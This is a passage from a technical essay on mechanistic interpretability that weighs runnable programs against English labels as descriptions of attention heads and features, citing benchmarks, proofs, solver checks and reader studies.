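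To confirm that a group of early heads copies names, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with those from a prompt that had a different name there. This directly tests what a head copies without changing where it reads. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

A suppressing head isn't always correcting another head's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small sorting network in which a copying head and a suppressing head attend to the same tokens. Because the two work in parallel, the suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output as input, and it seems only to adjust the result slightly.

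### Heads that apply a condition

The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B resemble a function that most programming languages include:

```python
def filter_items(items, condition):
    return [item for item in items if condition(item)]
```

The comparison is useful only if the heads keep the condition separate from the items. The experiment in which a transplanted query made the model pick a fruit instead of a vehicle suggests that they do. But the query could have contained the answer to the first request, such as "peach", and the heads could have matched that answer to a similar item. The researchers therefore took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit. The transfer still worked in 80% of cases, compared with 86% before.

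They also tested the keys, which should contain information about the items. After inserting the fruit query, they swapped the key vectors of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model named the unrelated item in 78% of cases. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for "fruit or vehicle", which worked in 65% of cases.

The same heads handled other conditions less consistently. Transfer worked in 84% of cases for people's professions, 58% for the country of a landmark and 50% for nationality. It also worked when the language or layout of the list changed. However, `condition` remains a vector inside the model. To run the function on a new list, a researcher would have to write a test for "is a fruit" or use Llama's own query.

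The function also leaves out what happens after the selection. In multiple-choice prompts, the model has to answer with the item's letter instead of the item itself, so the same kind of selection must lead to a different output. Sen Sharma and colleagues treat turning the selection into an output as a separate step, which they call reduce.

To find out how much the model depends on these heads, the researchers made them read only from the first token, using questions the model had answered correctly. Blocking 79 heads this way lowered accuracy on picking one item to 22.5%, while blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The model depended less on the 64 heads the researchers had identified for counting the items that fit a condition, which a programmer would probably do by filtering the list and taking its length. Blocking these heads lowered accuracy only to 89.8%, so the model must have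 another way to count.

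## Does a program that passes its tests describe the component faithfully?

Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped queries and keys inside Llama-70B and got the results the filter function predicts, which is part of the evidence that the function describes the heads well. Most program descriptions have passed easier tests, and a wrong program can pass some of those.

### Five tests

Researchers can compare a program with a component in five main ways. The tests get harder from top to bottom.

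| Test | How a wrong program can still pass | What an English label needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Same attention pattern | It misses only the few positions where the head matters | A language model that predicts the weights from the label |
| Same output | It reaches the output by other steps | A language model that predicts the output from the label |
| The model still works with the program in place | The model doesn't need the component, or other parts make up for it | Simulated activations, or an ablation that researchers derive from the label |
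| Same behaviour on new kinds of input | It reaches the output by other steps there too | A language model that predicts behaviour on those inputs |
| Same internal steps | Another program passes as well | Researchers who rewrite the label as steps with intermediate values |

The order is only rough. For example, if later components don't use a head's output, a program can get the head's attention pattern badly wrong and the model will still work as before.

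All five tests can be applied to an English label, but its words must first be turned into numbers. If a language model does this, a failed test may result from the model's conversion rather than from the label. McDougall and colleagues did the conversion by hand when they turned their three-step description of copy suppression into an ablation, which took far more work than running a function.

Hayes and colleagues' replacement test supports their programs more strongly than their benchmark scores suggest. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the same heads did, at every replacement level they tried. In TinyLlama, replacement did better than deletion only when it covered more than about a quarter of the heads.

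To test internal steps, researchers change an intermediate value in both the program and the network and compare the results. For the last "b" in "abcab", for example, the RASP induction program looks for "b" among the stored previous tokens, "-abca", finds it at the position of "c" and predicts "c". If we swap the stored values at the third and fourth positions, the stored "b" moves to the position of the second "a", and the program predicts "a". Researchers can make the same swap in the part of the network's residual stream where the previous-token head writes. If the network also switches to "a", it probably uses this step.

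Hayes and colleagues' replacements insert only the finished attention pattern, so they don't test steps in this way. A program might predict the pattern well by using a grammar parser to find the subject of a sentence, but this wouldn't show that the head's queries and keys contain any information about grammar.

### Words and code on one benchmark

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) scores English descriptions and code written for the same functions. The benchmark has more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. A language model chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function. For the 1,000 functions on strings, it writes both an English description and a Python function.

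| Model | Python | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The two columns come from different tests, so the much higher English scores don't necessarily mean that English describes the functions better. The researchers ran the Python on ten inputs per function and required each output to match the correct string exactly. For the English, another language model read the description and tried to pick the matching example out of three, two of which came from other functions. Guessing would score 0.33, so neither Llama model's descriptions helped it choose.

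One function turns "apple" into "flppa" by moving the last letter forward in the alphabet and reversing the word. The description "reverses the word" is incomplete, but the judge would probably still choose "flppa" if the alternatives were "APPLE" and "bpple". A Python program that only reverses the word returns "elppa" and fails. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test for English is more forgiving. A fair comparison would use the three-way choice for both English descriptions and programs.

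The benchmark also shows that the choice of inputs matters. Some functions have hidden exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and GPT-4 could miss these when it chose all the inputs itself. Giving it some examples to start from raised its score on functions of this type from 0.78 to 0.92. The models are from 2023, so current ones would probably do better in both formats. None of the functions are attention heads, and the language models could see only inputs and outputs.

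### What running code adds

Programmers can pause a program in a debugger and look at every variable. Friedman, Wettig and Chen used ordinary code-analysis tools to trace errors in their Transformer Programs. Those traces also explain the networks' errors, because the programs match their networks exactly. If a program only approximates a head and makes an error that the head doesn't, a debugger can show how the program made the error but not how the head avoided it.

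Code also makes it easy to search for inputs on which two descriptions disagree. For the GPT-2 head in the prompt about Lily, both "reads from itself" and "reads from every copy of itself so far" fit. This code compares them on short strings:

```python
from itertools import product

def itself(tokens):
    n = range(len(tokens))
    return [[float(i == j) for j in n] for i in n]

def copies(tokens):
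    n = range(len(tokens))
    rows = [[float(j <= i and tokens[i] == tokens[j]) for j in n] for i in n]
    return [[w / sum(row) for w in row] for row in rows]

for length in range(1, 4):
    for tokens in product("ab", repeat=length):
        if itself(tokens) != copies(tokens):
            print(tokens)
```

The first string it prints is "aa", where the second "a" gives all its attention to itself under one description and half under the other.

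A computer can check every input if there are few enough. Strings of length 8 made from 8 symbols give $8^8$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and checking them all at 10,000 per second takes about 28 minutes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of only ten tokens give $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years.

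Researchers therefore have to sample. If a program matches on all of $n$ random inputs, its true error rate $p$ could still be as high as

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 256 matches, that is about 1.2%. This applies only to inputs of the same kind, and only if the researchers didn't use them to choose the description. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, selected a circuit for closing brackets that was right on all 256 prompts used to choose it. On 256 new prompts it was right on 247.

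Instead of sampling inputs, a researcher can sometimes use a solver, which is software that reasons about logical and arithmetic formulas. The solver either finds an input on which a program and a network disagree or proves that there is none. Somani did this for circuits that choose between a single and a double closing quote or keep track of brackets. The circuits were hard to encode, so the solver worked with small networks that imitated them. The bracket program passed. The quote program had agreed with its circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input, `! " !`, on which they differed. The program output a double quote, which looks correct, but a faithful description would have to output a single quote, as the circuit did.

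### Proofs that are shorter than checking everything

The strongest kind of check so far uses a description of a network to prove how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

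They describe the head as attending more to larger numbers and copying what it reads. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so for the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the number 40 gets $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53%, of the attention. A program with hard attention would give it 100%, so it would produce the right output but match the attention pattern poorly.

The proof is a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The calculation assumes the worst case for anything the description leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy is low when the description omits something important.

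The description reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which leaves on the order of $64^3$ cases. For example, if the network is right on all the simpler inputs that combine 25 and 12 with either 10 or 7, it must also be right on the input 10, 25, 7, 12, because attention averages what it reads.

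| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full description | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the description is incomplete and the shorter proofs have to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length. These proofs assume that only a number's size affects attention, and the guarantee was higher for networks in which this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, because a good explanation gives a high guarantee with little computation.

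The main obstacle to a proof is small errors that nobody can explain. They largely cancel out in a real network, but a proof has to count them as adding up unless someone can show why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. This problem probably gets worse with every added layer.

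According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers proved useful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. They still had to write the proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the key bottleneck for larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies only that a mechanism found on one input persists under small numerical changes. Its bounds become loose at the size of GPT-2, and it doesn't cover replacing one token with another, the change that matters most for a program that reads text.

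### Exact checks on a modified model

Somani also tried changing the model until exact checks became possible. Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters, replacing attention heads with small programs and retraining the model to restore its behaviour. In one run, the retrained model's predictions were almost exactly right (a KL divergence of $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$), but it had learned to bypass the programs. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a model uses the programs inserted into it.

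After the two heads that Somani planned to replace were deleted, a model the size of GPT-2 still chose the right closing quote on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. Other parts of the model could already do the task without those heads, so a program that did nothing could have scored 98% on a test of the model's answers.

Somani then froze all the weights except those that carry information through the program heads. With the programs deleted, the model is now exactly the same before and after training, so training can't create a new bypass. The final circuit has three connections and runs from the input through the first MLP and one program head to the scores for the two quotes. An exact check of all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds and proved that the circuit chooses the right quote for every one and that each connection is necessary for half of them.

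The check also covered infinitely many small disturbances. Let $m$ be the right quote's lead over the wrong one, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the vectors that convert the residual stream into their scores. If every entry of the residual stream changes by at most $\epsilon$, the lead shrinks by at most $\epsilon \sum_k |u_k - u'_k|$. The answer is therefore safe as long as

$$m > \epsilon \sum_k |u_k - u'_k| ,$$

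which held on every prompt for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

These are much stronger guarantees than a high IoU, but they apply only to the modified model and the listed prompts. Somani doesn't claim that the original head followed the program, and the solver found an unlisted input on which the circuit fails.

### Same outputs, different steps

Even a perfect match on every input may leave several programs to choose from. The spring task of Zhang and colleagues shows this with two formulas. Their network normally learns to compute each output $y_t$ from the current input $x_t$ and its last two outputs:

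$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t .$$

The same formula one step earlier is $y_{t-1} = y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$. Substituting this for $y_{t-1}$ gives

$$y_t = (y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}) - y_{t-2} + x_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1} .$$

The network learned this derived formula when the researchers hid the last two outputs from it. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and all earlier values are 0, both formulas give 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. But attention has to fetch different values for each formula. The original needs the outputs from one and two steps back, while the derived one needs the output from three steps back and the previous input.

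The formulas agree on every ordinary input, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we overwrite the third output with 10 before the network computes the fourth, the original formula gives $10 - 1 + 0 = 9$. The derived formula still gives −1, because it doesn't use the third output at that step. Choosing the simpler formula wouldn't settle which is faithful, since both have three terms.

Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could enumerate its possible circuits. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons can be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes more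 than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from formulas to neurons. XOR has many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They took two candidate formulas, looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values, and tested each choice by interventions. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each formula. Larger networks had more such placements, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one valid placement.

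I think these numbers overstate the problem for attention heads. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so the data can rule out very few explanations, whereas researchers can test a head on thousands of sentences. The networks also had no attention. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that fewer explanations fit richer tasks. But size alone doesn't solve the problem, since they still found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

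They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Similarly, either spring formula would work for predicting a network's outputs, but editing the network requires knowing which formula it uses.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks' methods without writing down either one. They make variants of each network by changing only parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score ranges from 0, when this is always the case, to 1, when it happens only half the time and the networks are indistinguishable. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored an average of 0.13 against Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies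 had also found different circuits in the two families.

Researchers could test a RASP program by building networks known to follow it and comparing them with the trained one. The test would probably be better at ruling out a program than at confirming one, because even different sorting programs looked fairly similar.

### Inputs unlike the test data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers simplified this layer by reducing its queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. On bracket structures from the training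 data, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often differed from it.

They also replaced the second layer's softmax attention with hard attention, as a RASP program would. The modified network's predictions still matched the original's on new structures, but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original got about 75% right and the hard-attention version did slightly better. A program that reads only from the most recent unmatched bracket could therefore succeed where the real network fails, which is a serious flaw if the program is meant to anticipate the network's failures.

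Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger code-completion models when they tested them on programming languages missing from the training data. They suggest that the gaps may be larger on tasks where a model has to use one particular feature precisely, such as matching brackets, and operational components do this kind of work.

A network can also follow different rules on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both of these programs fit the data perfectly:

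```python
def equal_count(s):
    return s.count("(") == s.count(")")

def nested(s):
    depth = 0
    for bracket in s:
        depth += 1 if bracket == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
    return depth == 0
```

The programs `nested` and `equal_count` disagree on strings like ")(", where the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong. On 1,000 such strings, some networks followed `nested`, others followed `equal_count`, and a third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The third group can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong and these networks were almost perfect. So none of the three rules describes what they do on both kinds of input.

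The heads were no easier to describe. Some heads attend to the places where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones so far, or to all the other places. Networks with such heads usually followed `nested`. But when Li and colleagues made all heads attend evenly, some of these networks got better at rejecting badly nested strings, so their heads' original attention patterns had been making them follow the rule less well. Hayes and colleagues cite this study as a reason to describe even heads that a model doesn't need, since their patterns may still help predict what it will do.

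One common type of these heads switches between the two patterns depending on how the string ends, and 25% of the heads of this type behaved differently on the new strings. A program fitted to familiar strings would wrongly predict what these heads do on the new ones. Testing the program by replacement on familiar strings might not reveal the error, because making attention uniform lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average. The effects of making attention uniform on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

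Hayes and colleagues measured the fit of their programs only on simple stories, so some of the programs may fail in the same way on other text.

### Programs that rely on another model

The language model that writes Hayes and colleagues' programs can use spaCy and NLTK, two software libraries for analysing text. With these, a program can apply a grammatical rule in one line, such as making each verb attend to its subject. But spaCy's standard parsers are themselves trained neural networks. The line is readable because the parser finds the subject, and the reader can't inspect how the parser does that either. In GPT-2, programs based on grammar are most common for heads in the middle layers, so the descriptions there may depend on the parser more than elsewhere.

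If a program that relies on a parser fails, its rule may be wrong or the parser may have misread the sentence. Researchers could check by running the program with a different parser. They should also report which parser version they used, because an update could change the program's output even if its code stays the same.

Some of the functions in *FIND* go further and put an English question to Vicuna, an open language model. Slightly simplified, one looks like this:

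```python
concept = "road transport"

def f(word):
    question = f"Return 1 if '{word}' is related to {concept}, otherwise 0."
    return vicuna_probability_of_1(question)
```

This code is runnable, but the only part specific to the function is the English phrase "road transport". Vicuna determines what the phrase covers, giving "bus" 0.98, "scooter" 0.54, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13. A program like this is precise only because it uses one particular model to interpret its ambiguous label, and another model would give other numbers.

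The rule about Canadian cities and "speaks" has the same problem. A program for it needs a test such as `is_canadian_city(word)`. If the test uses a fixed list, a reader can check every answer, but the list must either include or omit London, which is a city in Ontario as well as the capital of England. A language model could use the context to decide, but then the explanation of one network would contain another. In either case, researchers would have to check separately that the network they are describing classifies words the same way.

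Somani avoids the problem by letting programs use only token identities and positions. This restriction helps make exact checks possible, but it excludes heads that respond to a word's meaning in context.

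## Are programs harder to read than English labels?

A program usually takes more effort to read than a label such as "previous-token head". It is longer, the reader has to know the programming language, and someone who follows every line may still not realize what the component is for.

Length is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure. Hayes and colleagues used about 3.5 million tokens of language model output to write fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for attention heads, so each program took at least 875 tokens on average. Boggust and colleagues found that the labels from a common method for describing features in English averaged 30 tokens. The comparison is rough, because heads and features are different things to describe, and every program for a head contains some routine code, such as code to split the sentence into tokens. Still, a person could skim a hundred labels in a few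 minutes, but not a hundred of these programs.

Short code can also be hard to read. The D-RASP program for finding the most frequent letter has only three lines, but a reader has to know that an `aggregate` without a selector averages over the whole string.

### One case per position

The purpose of a component can disappear even in very simple code. The Transformer Program that finds names in news sentences contains a head that copies a variable from the previous word. With shorter names and a more compact layout, its code begins:

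```python
def predicate(q, k):
    if q == 2: return k == 1
    if q == 3: return k == 2
    if q == 4: return k == 3
    # and so on, one case per position
```

The network reads sentences of up to 32 words, so the list has about 30 cases. Friedman and colleagues put a comment above the list that summarizes it as "Copy var3 from previous token". Anyone who knows Python can follow the code, but most readers would need the comment, or several minutes, to see the pattern.

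Even the comment doesn't explain why the head copies `var3`. A reader has to look at the classifier to learn that it uses the copied value to recognise places. A label such as "checks for a preposition before a name" would make this purpose clear immediately, but it would be slightly wrong because the value covers more than prepositions.

Friedman and colleagues discuss whether their programs are easier to understand than ordinary networks. They say that a reader can trace how information moves, but that programs for harder tasks, such as the 300-line sorting program, are better understood as a collection of separate functions than as one algorithm. They accept that such programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

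### How well do people read formal rules?

Robotics researchers have tested how well people can read formal descriptions. Many state a robot's behaviour in signal temporal logic, a notation for specifying what must be true and when. For example, $G_{[0,30]}(d > 1)$ means the distance $d$ to an opponent stays above 1 at every step from 0 to 30, and $F_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{flag}} = 0)$ means the robot reaches the flag at some step in that period.

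Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave each of 62 people 30 sets of such rules, along with a map for a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win, whether it could still lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The participants saw the rules as formulas, as decision trees, and as English text with one condition per line and nested conditions indented. They tended to prefer the text, and several said it was closer to natural language. But the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

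People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most experienced participants were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants overall were too willing to accept a set of rules. When the robot could obey the rules and still lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

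In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. This time the 55 participants chose between only two answers. One group just read the rules. The other two had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they answered, and software checked the routes for one of these groups.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
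|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, although drawing routes took about twice as long. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to follow. One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. This is better because a single losing route is enough to reject a set of rules that no number of winning routes could confirm.

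Both tasks are harder than predicting what a head does on one sentence. The participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed, whereas a program for a head returns one attention pattern per sentence. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those readers did better, though they had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. The robot game results apply more directly to questions about all inputs, such as whether a head ever skips the word "not". A reader who sees a program behave as expected on a few sentences could make the same mistake as the participants who stopped at the first winning plan.

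Researchers often claim that a notation is readable without testing whether people can read it. Siu and colleagues searched ten years of papers for claims that temporal logic is interpretable, and none of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on people. Hayes and colleagues also call their programs human-readable, but they report no test with readers.

### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues tested their notation, the semantic regex, on readers. A semantic regex describes the text that activates a feature. It uses a small set of building blocks loosely modelled on regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use to find text.

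| Building block | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Forms of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Members of a category | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | "9 p.m." |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state", but not in "blue skies" |

An author can also mark a part as optional or allow alternatives. To develop these building blocks, the researchers looked through thousands of features and added a new block whenever a common pattern required it.

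In the study, GPT-4o-mini wrote semantic regexes for features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and also wrote English labels for them using two standard methods. One English method shows GPT-4o-mini 20 marked texts and produces long labels. The other lists the activation of every token in five texts and produces short ones. The accuracy figures below are for GPT-2, and the length figures cover both models.

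| | Semantic regex | Long English | Short English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Identical description from different examples | 33.6% | 0.0% | 12.2% |

Clarity measures whether new texts written from the description activate the feature. Faithfulness here measures whether the description fits what the model writes when the researchers strengthen the feature.

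Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English. That holds for clarity, but long English labels did better on the other three measures, and short ones also did better on faithfulness. In a statistical test that allowed a shortfall of 5%, the regexes passed on clarity for all three sets of features studied, but on detection only for GPT-2. The regexes' scores may slightly understate what the notation can do, because GPT-4o-mini had to learn it from a short description and sometimes misused it.

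For the study with readers, the researchers recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and selected 12 GPT-2 features that had accurate descriptions in both formats. Each participant received three semantic regexes and three long English labels, all for different features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was

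$$\max(\text{activation on the three phrases}) - \text{activation on the near miss},$$

which is high only if a reader knows where the feature stops as well as what it responds to.

Readers of the semantic regex did as well as or better than readers of the English label on 9 of the 12 features. One feature responds to forms of "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction, which misled one participant into offering a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, included no such explanation. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", every reader of the regex included "p.m.", while one reader of the English label wrote an evening time without it.

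English labels did much better on two features. One responds to days of the week, most strongly within full sentences. Many people who saw the regex `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only a little. The English label mentioned specific events, and people who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

Only about six people read each description, and Boggust and colleagues present the study as a source of qualitative insight. They compared the regexes only with the long English labels. Several errors came from unnecessary details, which a short English label could also have avoided, so the benefit may come from brevity as much as from structure. The study does weaken the objection from Huang, Geiger and colleagues that readers would need special training for a stricter language. Participants were given a short explanation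 and one example, and they asked more questions about the English labels than about the regexes. But they were AI experts, so they were probably used to this kind of notation.

A semantic regex can't describe most operational components because it only specifies which text activates a feature. It can't express that one position reads from another. It also has no variables, so it can't express "an earlier copy of the current token", which is what an induction head looks for. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could be designed for attention heads. Researchers could test such a language, or Python, in much the same way, by giving some people a label and others a program and asking both groups to mark which earlier token a given word reads from.

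### Making code easier to read

Some programs are hard to read only because of how a script wrote them. Zhang and colleagues shorten theirs by dropping variables that have little weight in the final answer, and ordinary algebra can shorten them further. Their program for comparing two bits simplifies to $x + y - 2xy$. A programmer who knows that the inputs are bits would write `x != y`, but this last step is correct only for bits. If both inputs are 2, the formula gives −4, while `x != y` is false, which counts as 0. A simplified description can therefore be accurate for fewer inputs than the code it replaces.

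The list of positions can be shortened without any such loss. In the small network that answers 1 for "a1b2b2a", the code for the previous-token head takes 17 lines. This version makes the head read from the same place at every position:

```python
def predicate_1(q_position, k_position):
    if q_position == 9:
        return k_position == 0
    return k_position == q_position - 1
```

The rule and its exception are now both obvious. Position 9 is the last possible position in a sequence, so no later position can use what the head writes there. This may be why training never corrected the exception.

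Huang and colleagues shorten programs by naming common operations, such as `k==q-1` for reading from the previous position. Their stated aim is to make the programs easier for people to interpret, and a reader has to learn each name only once. But the names describe only how the operations treat ordinary tokens. A separate setting covers markers, such as the one between the input and the answer. In the program for copying a string, this setting makes the network begin with the first token, so someone who reads only the names would not know how the copy starts.

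Familiar names can also make readers careless. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real-world things, the participants used everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. Similarly, a reader may assume that a function called `attend_to_subject` finds the subject correctly.

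Pseudocode avoids most of the unfamiliar notation. Friedman and colleagues explain one head of their 300-line sorting program with a two-line comment like this: if the current position is early, look for a 1, and if it is late, look for a 4. The actual code is more specific.

| Position | What the comment suggests | What the code looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–6 | 4, from some unstated point | 4 |
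| 7 | 4 | 0 |

The comment doesn't specify where "early" stops, and it is wrong at both ends of the sequence. These errors probably do no harm, because those positions hold start and end markers instead of numbers to sort. Only the code specifies what happens if the sequence contains two 1s or none.

The indented text in the robot study, which was close to pseudocode, made people feel more comfortable but not more accurate. Pseudocode is therefore a poor final description when runnable code is available. It is more useful when runnable code would be enormous, as for copy suppression in GPT-2.

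Code with a one-line English summary shows both a program's purpose and its details. Readers can use the summary to decide which programs to open, but they may read nothing else. Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort their programs into six categories based on the summaries written inside them, and they warn that this sorting may hide significant differences in behaviour. A wrong summary also causes no error, because the computer ignores it when running the code.

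Researchers could reduce this risk by testing the summary against the program. "Reads from the previous token" is easy to check by counting how often the program gives that token its largest weight. If the summary then includes the result and the main exception, readers know how far to trust it. Researchers could also use the program to find difficult examples. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people edge cases, in which a system obeys its rules but not their intention. For a Python program, a search like the one that found the string "aa" could produce them. Combining a tested summary with the program seems the best remedy, because it adds only one sentence to read and the code is still there to run.

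### When a language model reads the code

A person may not need to read the program if a language model can read it and answer questions about it. The program's length and the person's knowledge of Python then matter much less. The model can also tailor its explanation to the reader, who might want one sentence on a head's purpose or a description of its behaviour on a particular word.

In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) measured how well a language model can explain code. GPT-4 read a program and explained it in plain English, without programming terms. A second copy of GPT-4 then tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. It made five attempts, and the score was how similarly the best one behaved to the original program.

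In the first test, GPT-4 rebuilt all ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting. In the second, it rebuilt none of the programs for the same tasks that came from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. One contest program lists subsets of a set of items using a hidden step that changes a character in each selected item. GPT-4 described these items as "greater than normal", which would mean nothing to a reader who hadn't seen the code.

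The second experiment is closer to the programs that researchers extract from networks, which often contain redundant parts. It used 20 programs, written by a search algorithm, that play a strategy game. Programs rebuilt from the explanations chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of situations. This fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 lines that had no effect on play, and to 73.2% with 23 such lines. A program picked at random from the same set agreed with the original just as often (73.3%), so by this measure the explanations had become useless. Removing dead code therefore helped GPT-4 as well as people. Current models read code far better than GPT-4 did, so they can probably handle much more dead code.

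The explanations were informative. When GPT-4 wrote a program for the game using an explanation, the program matched the original's wins, draws and losses against ten opponents in 84% of games, compared with 42% without an explanation. But Bashir and colleagues regard studies with people as the gold standard, because a language model may have information that the intended reader lacks. An explanation that is sufficient for a model trained on thousands of articles about attention heads might not help a newcomer.

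The person also has to trust the model's answer, and code makes some answers easy to check. If someone asks where "sat" reads from in "The cat sat down", the model can run the function and show the row for "sat" in the attention pattern. With only an English label, its answer would be a guess about what the label implies. Running the function can't show what the head is for, so an answer to that question is a new English label that needs testing like any other.
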